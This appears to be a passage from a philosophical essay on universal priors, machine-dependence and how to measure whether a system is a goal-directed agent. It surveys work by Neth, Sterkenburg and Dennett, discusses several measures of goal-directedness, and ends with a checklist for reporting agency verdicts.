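Defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. All universal priors assign probability zero to the same events, so their predictions almost surely converge by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

Neth accepts this but points out that nobody can compute a universal prior, so people and computers have to approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Different computable approximations need not converge.

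The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prediction method, we can build a sequence that the method keeps failing to predict. Each bit is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

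Another method may predict the same sequence easily. For example, if a method treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sequence that defeats it is all 0s. Suppose 0 stands for a left turn and a robot always turns left. After a million left turns, an observer who uses this method still gives a right turn a probability of one half, while an observer who allowed for habits from the start is almost certain of another left turn. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart about such cases. If one prior gives positive probability to something that a second prior rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

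Defenders of the universal prior lose guaranteed convergence if they rely on computable approximations, but nobody can compute the prior itself. They could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would build in assumptions about the world that the universal prior was supposed to avoid. They could also say that they hold the uncomputable prior and only use approximations to report it, but Neth doubts that a physical system can hold such a prior.

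The dilemma undermines the claim to universality more than it does small comparisons such as the maze. If two observers use the same list of contexts and both give some weight to every set of move probabilities, they agree on which events have probability zero, so their device predictions will almost surely converge. They may still disagree about the class, as the observers in the corridor did.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a philosophical assessment, is sceptical about the whole programme. Sterkenburg points out that if two people fix their machines and then study longer and longer records, their description lengths per symbol converge. But if the record is already fixed when they choose their machines, the lengths can differ by any amount. The convergence result therefore doesn't apply to an observer who has one record of one system and is still choosing a machine.

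Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to approximate a universal prior is nearly empty. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and computation limit. Both the maze comparison with its four balloons and one that included a contrived goal for the circling triangle would qualify.

He also argues that a preference for simplicity may contribute nothing to the success of universal prediction. A universal prior predicts well in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and we can define the same set of priors in ways that don't obviously favour short programs. When a goal and a rule make the same predictions, only the preference for shorter programs separates them, and the success of universal prediction is no evidence that this preference chooses correctly between agent and device.

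Sterkenburg allows that someone might find a good argument for a particular machine, but suspects it would really be an argument for a particular bias. He thinks it would be better to examine the biases that people's methods already have. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise accept that any prior can look like a preference for simplicity in a suitable code. Their agreed machine is a convention that can help people compare results even if it isn't uniquely correct.

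### Relative, frame-dependent or impossible to measure

Orseau and colleagues deliberately made their verdict relative to the observer's two mixtures, and they subtitled their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency*. They never claimed to have found a machine-independent answer.

Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on a reference frame, meaning the commitments an observer brings to the question. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals and adapt to its experience. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on the frame. In the maze, for example, Orseau and colleagues drew the boundary around the triangle and left out the person steering it.

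In physics, measurements can depend on the observer's frame and still be largely objective. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform measure different speeds for a falling cup, but they can convert one speed into the other, and they agree on whether the cup breaks. Description lengths can't be converted as precisely between machines. The lengths of the translators limit how much the odds can change from one machine to another, but don't determine the new odds. Observers who use different languages can still agree on what a given goal or rule predicts in a given test, much as the two people agree about the cup.

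Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They find problems with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and suggest modelling goal-directedness as something that emerges when many agents interact. If an objective measure has to be free of any choice of classes, weights or language, the results on contrived goals and rigged machines support their conclusion. The maze calculation is objective in the weaker sense that anyone who makes the same stated choices gets the same number, but it can't show that those choices were right.

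### Real patterns in different languages

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett suggested how beliefs and goals could be real without being separate objects inside the head. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if the data has a description shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise.

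Suppose such a picture has 900 dots, so that a plain list takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 1 per cent of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 73 bits. Even with a short description of the bars added, this saves roughly 800 bits. With 25 per cent noise, the exceptions take about 730 bits and the saving is less than 170. With 50 per cent noise, there is no saving.

If a new language needs an extra 232 bits to describe the bars, it wipes out the saving for the picture with 25 per cent noise, but the picture with 1 per cent noise still has a description shorter than the list. A rigged language can also give a one-bit name to a picture of pure noise, so if a short description in some language were enough to make a pattern real, every picture would contain a real pattern.

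The best reply is that few pictures can have short names. If an observer fixes the language before seeing the pictures, pure noise will yield a ten-bit saving less than once in a thousand pictures. If the language keeps saving bits on new pictures from the same source, luck becomes an implausible explanation. The translator adds its bits only once, while the savings keep growing, so observers with different languages will eventually agree that the source has a pattern. This fits Dennett's emphasis on prediction, since someone who sees a real pattern can use it to win bets.

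The reply shows that a pattern can be real in every language, but it doesn't single out one description of it. Dennett accepted this, and imagined two people who find different patterns in the same data, dismiss different parts as noise, and both make a profit from their predictions. In his view, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. Observers of the circling triangle can likewise agree that its moves are highly regular. If a rule and a contrived goal capture that regularity equally well, compressibility alone doesn't show whether the triangle is an agent or a device.

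### Measures that drop program length

Some measures of agency don't count program bits, so they need no reference machine. Each depends on another choice instead.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does, using policies that are as random as possible for a given level of success. With four possible moves, encoding each move under random choice takes 2 bits, so a triangle that always makes the single best move for a balloon scores 2 bits per step. If the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score across a set of candidate utility functions, so it depends on the set chosen. If the set covered only the four balloons, the circling triangle would score little or nothing. Adding the triangle's contrived goal would raise its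 score to the maximum, because the measure doesn't penalize long goals.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal experiments to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires to a robot's motors, so that the command to turn left makes it turn right. A robot that can relearn the way to its charger will change its policy, but one with a fixed table of commands won't. The answer depends on which variables and interventions the experimenter considers. A thermostat fails the test on its own, because it keeps following the same rule if someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater. If the experiment also covers the designers, who would change the rule in the next model, the policy does adapt.

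Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system can be consistently interpreted as solving a decision problem in which it can't observe everything that matters. An *interpretation map* assigns beliefs about the world to each of the system's internal states. These beliefs must update by Bayes' rule, and every action must be optimal given them. The result depends on the map and the decision problem, and Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. Even a system with one internal state can pass if the inputs in the decision problem carry no information and all actions earn the same reward.

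### How to report a verdict

A probability of "agent" on its own doesn't tell readers which of these choices it depends on. A report would be more useful if it included the following:

1. **The classes and priors.** List the goals and rules that were available, their weights, the inputs that devices could use, the model of mistakes, and anything the agent got for free, such as a map. If the weights come from program lengths, name the language and publish the programs, since a shorter program may turn up later.
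2. **The margin in bits.** When the comparison is between one goal and one rule, give the contributions of the prior and the record separately.
3. **The re-weightings that the verdict survives.** Give the number of bits that would reverse it, and recalculate it over a range of reasonable priors and in several existing languages.
4. **A test that would separate the hypotheses.** Describe a situation in which they predict different behaviour, and estimate how many bits each trial would provide.

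A report on the run to the magenta balloon would list the four balloon goals, the devices' limited input, the uniform priors and the agent's map, which added no bits to its total. It would also give the margin of 9.9 bits and state that ten extra bits in the name of the magenta goal would reverse the verdict, while the effect of the quarter prior is unknown. A good test would be to move the balloon out of sight of the original path and start the triangle from the same place. An agent that wanted the balloon would head for its new position, while a device would tend to repeat its old moves as long as the cells ahead looked the same.

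For the robot that has met only locked chests, the margin is almost the same, 10 bits in favour of one terminal goal, but a report would show that all of it comes from the prior. The test is to open the chest in advance and see whether the robot still detours to the key. As few as four such detours could reverse the verdict.
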